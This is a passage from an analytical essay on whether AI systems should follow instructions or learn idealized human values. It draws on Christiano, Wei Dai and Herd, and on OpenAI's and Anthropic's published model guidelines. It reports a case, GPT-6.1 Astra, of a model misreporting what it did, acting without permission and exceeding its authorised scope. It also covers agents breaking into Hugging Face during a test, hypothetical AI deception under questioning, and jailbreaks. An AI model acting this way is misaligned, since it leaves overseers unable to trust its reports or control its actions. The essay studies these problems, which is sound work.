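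He allows some exceptions, such as a system that needs only a range of acceptable outcomes. He also thinks weaker forms of corrigibility could help temporarily while people work out what to aim at. His claim is about powerful systems making long-term decisions, so it doesn't rule out starting with instructions. But it does suggest that relying on instructions gets harder as systems become more persuasive, which is also when it matters most.

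Christiano replied in a comment that we can judge what a system is trying to do without judging the outcome. He would ask it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it answered that it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it to stop influencing him in ways he didn't currently endorse, and it would change its behaviour. If it lied, he could ask related questions and look for inconsistencies, and it would have to tell more and more elaborate lies to keep up the deception. The system would therefore either be behaving corrigibly or be working hard to mislead him. Christiano hopes these two cases are different enough to define corrigibility, even if people rarely run the test.

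Armstrong thought this was an improvement but pointed out that truthful answers can mislead. The valet could truthfully say that he was trying to help his employer write the will to the best of his abilities. The test also doesn't help with the charities, where the valet may have no hidden aim and must still decide what to mention first.

Another commenter suggested a partial answer to that case. The system would be wrong to emphasise administrative costs to make its own work easier, but it could acceptably do so if it had noticed that the billionaire was frugal. Ideally, it would describe the different ways he could be persuaded and ask which he would endorse. The donor's assistant could likewise explain that individual stories would probably lead him towards one charity and cost figures towards another, and let him choose where to begin.

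This requires the assistant to predict how it will influence the donor, which is difficult, but not to decide what he should conclude. It relies on some normative assumptions, such as that he should know about influences before they affect him, but these are much weaker than a full account of his idealized values. They seem sufficient for a gift of $1,000. They are less reassuring for a system that talks to most of humanity, because people may not know how they want to be influenced, and explaining the choice to them also influences it.

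### Values that change during the wait

Wei Dai, who has written about the role of philosophy in AI safety, made the same point in his exchange with Christiano. He imagines an AI that tells its user he probably ought to value something he doesn't yet value, and offers to go through the arguments for and against. The AI is completely honest, but it misunderstands moral philosophy in a way that leads it to give some kinds of argument too much weight. It also explains arguments clearly, which makes them convincing. The user could ask any number of questions, get honest answers to all of them, and still end up with a mistaken view.

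Wei Dai argues that if the system serves the user as he was before the conversation, nothing brings it back towards his earlier view once he has changed his mind. If it serves him as he is now, it can keep improving its understanding of him, but it also changes the person it is trying to understand, so small errors could accumulate.

Suppose the assistant slightly overrates causes with measurable results when it explains the donor's options. Each December, he moves $30 more from the theatre to malaria nets than he would have after a balanced account. He approves every change, and $30 is too small to stand out from the ordinary variation in his giving. After ten years, the error has moved $300 of his gift. If someone then builds a reflective learner for him, it will start from preferences the assistant has already shifted.

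Christiano accepts that the system should serve the current user. He wants it to influence the user's values in the way the user wants, so that people do no worse than they would through ordinary reflection. It could avoid irreversible commitments when its user would want it to be cautious. He doesn't expect it to eliminate moral error, which people also risk when they deliberate without help. He thinks other changes over the last few centuries, such as new kinds of work, compulsory schooling and weaker family ties, may have had larger effects that people never endorsed.

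That comparison is partly fair, since nobody thinks people's values would stay fixed without AI. Wei Dai answered that AI systems may come to mediate most human interaction, which no earlier technology did, and that caution about values might not work when everything else was changing quickly. He says he is asking only for a system that is as competent at philosophy as at science and persuasion, not one that never makes moral mistakes.

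Christiano agrees that this imbalance could arise, because AI may be especially good at tasks that give rapid feedback, and moral philosophy gives very little. He sees it as a real problem, but one that is separate from corrigibility and less urgent. The two largely agree about what corrigibility leaves unsolved, but disagree about how much harm that could do.

Their disagreement matters for the staging argument. If the errors are small, people lose little by leaving idealized values for later, but if the errors are large, the delay may damage the evidence that a later system would need. A system aimed from the start at a suitably idealized version of the donor's earlier values might eventually undo the damage, but building it would require solving the problems that Herd hoped to postpone.

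### Who gives the instructions

"Do what the principal says" also leaves open who the principal is. The donor and his wife may share the account and disagree about the theatre. A fraudster may imitate his voice. If he dies, the assistant needs to know whether to obey his widow, his executor or nobody. Herd lists the same problems for AGI, including conflicts within a group and succession. He says he has no good solutions, though he isn't sure how serious the problems are.

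Herd is more worried about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Training a system to be more obedient could make the problem worse, because it might also obey people without authority more readily. Developers could give fewer people access to the most powerful systems, or have a second system look for suspicious prompts. Herd thinks these measures would help but probably wouldn't be perfect.

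Even a perfectly obedient system is only as safe as its instructions, which may be foolish or malicious. The risk grows as more people control such systems, and Herd suspects that AGI would favour whoever attacked first. He thinks early government control is the only realistic way to limit AGI's spread. He notes that the United States and Russia cooperated to slow the spread of nuclear weapons under similar incentives. In his earlier essay, he also feared that believing they could control a superintelligence would encourage people to race to build one. He thinks Harms's target doesn't solve these problems either.

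A commenter on Herd's 2025 essay argues that the risk of harm to other people shortens the time for which following instructions is enough. As systems become more capable, users will find more ways to ask for things that harm others, intentionally or not. Developers can't list all of these in advance, so the system will have to weigh the consequences for others, which requires a good grasp of human values. Herd agreed that developers might try combining instruction-following with moral judgment, though he had assumed that they would let instructions outweigh the system's judgment.

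This is a strong argument for building systems that care about people other than the principal, but a much weaker one for idealizing the principal's values. As Gabriel pointed out, a fully informed person who reasons well can still be cruel, so a system that acted on a cruel man's idealized values might be cruel more effectively. CEV addresses this by including everyone's wishes, but that brings back the question of how to combine them.

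### What would end "for now"

Herd hopes that instruction-following can serve as a "stepping-stone to value alignment". It would only have to work well enough, for long enough, for people to use the resulting systems to solve that harder problem. People could then take a long period of reflection to decide what to do in the far future.

It is hard to tell when instruction-following systems have succeeded at working out what people would want on reflection. Someone might ask a system for a method of doing this and receive a very persuasive one. They could check the method's proofs and its predictions about next month, but not what people would think after ten years. The system can speed up the search for a method without supplying the ground truth needed to check it.

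The helper may also be untrustworthy. Herd acknowledges that telling a system to be honest won't work if it is already deceiving its principal, and that developers would benefit from better ways to inspect its reasoning. He sees a particular danger when developers replace part of a system with a new, more capable design, because the replacement may behave differently in ways they can't easily see. If the instruction to be honest has at least some effect, he thinks people could use the system's answers to find and correct other faults. The staging argument depends most on gradual progress at this point.

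Principals may not want the first stage to end, either. Herd observes that the people building AGI have an extra motive to believe in instruction-following, because it leaves them in control. The same motive would tempt them to say that the system wasn't ready for anything else. The early agreement that Arbital suggests could help, particularly if it specified who would decide and what evidence they would need. The first stage may also be short. Herd expects it to last months or years, so it could end before anyone had finished the experiment on 1,500 donors, which would take more than a year.

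### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers have not chosen pure instruction-following. In its *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), OpenAI says it wants its models to empower users and developers, avoid serious harm, and protect the company from legal and reputational damage. Because these goals can conflict, OpenAI gives its models a "clearly defined chain of command".

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions may come from the company, from developers who build products with its models, and from users, and that the chain of command determines which apply. If the donor's assistant ran on such a model, the donor would be only one source of its instructions. The framework also says that when instructions leave out details, an agent should fill them in while carefully controlling its effects on the world, much like Herd's employee.

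OpenAI also says that, in training, it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its products that does the user no good. What benefits a user can differ from what he asks for, so this commitment requires someone to judge what is good for him, even if only to recognise when his time on a chatbot is wasted.

Anthropic starts from the model's character. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that the company has moved away from training Claude to follow a simple list of rules, and that its new constitution is meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic expresses the hope that people can help powerful models "embody the best in humanity". This aim is about values, and a principal's instructions don't determine what it requires.

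Amanda Askell wrote most of the constitution. Joe Carlsmith, whose doubts about idealized values come up in much of this debate, wrote significant parts of many sections, and several Claude models contributed. The models' contribution is a small example of Herd's fourth premise, since they helped people describe how AI systems should behave. It is weak evidence that AI systems could solve the harder problem, because people could read the draft and judge it by their present views.

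Both companies therefore combine obedience with other aims, as Herd expected. They face the problem he described with mixed training targets, however good instruction-following might be by itself. A model's behaviour can also differ from its published target, and OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A recent case shows how large that gap can be. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to tell users accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, which OpenAI calls a problem of "scope authorization".

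In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. An assistant for the donor would face the same trade-off on a smaller scale. If it took 200 small steps a month and asked about each one, he would spend more than three hours answering, at a minute each, and might as well manage the gift himself. But he might discover in January that an assistant that never asked had opened an account in his name.

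Earlier results had looked much better. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that, in a test of difficult or impossible tasks without production safeguards, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, also without the standard safeguards, in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. GPT-6 Astra's successor then did worse on OpenAI's own tests. A model can do very well on one test of obedience and fail another, and the next version can be less obedient.

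Rare failures matter too when an agent takes many steps. Herd suggests that even one failure in a thousand is far too many for safety, although a well-designed system might catch some of them. If each step has an independent one in a thousand chance of breaking an instruction, an agent that takes a thousand steps has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

The case counts against the staging argument's first premise, at least as people often understand it. A system can know what an instruction means without obeying it, so progress in understanding language doesn't guarantee progress in obedience. The case gives some support to the third premise, because OpenAI found the problem and withheld the model. But that support is limited, because testing before release doesn't catch every mistake in time. Mint also reports that earlier in the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke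 into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to complete a cybersecurity test.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows that instruction-following is an unsolved problem. But nothing in the reports suggests that the model ignored its limits because it lacked a good account of what its users would want on reflection, so the case doesn't show that learning this would have helped. A system that did learn it would still have to report its actions honestly and respect the limits people set. If it were very confident about what a user would want on reflection, it might have an additional reason to proceed without permission.

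OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company says that the model follows users' directions more closely when producing slides, documents and spreadsheets. That is welcome, but a model can format a spreadsheet exactly as its user asked and still exceed its authority when collecting the figures. OpenAI had also recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access limits the damage a disobedient model can do, but may not make the model more obedient.
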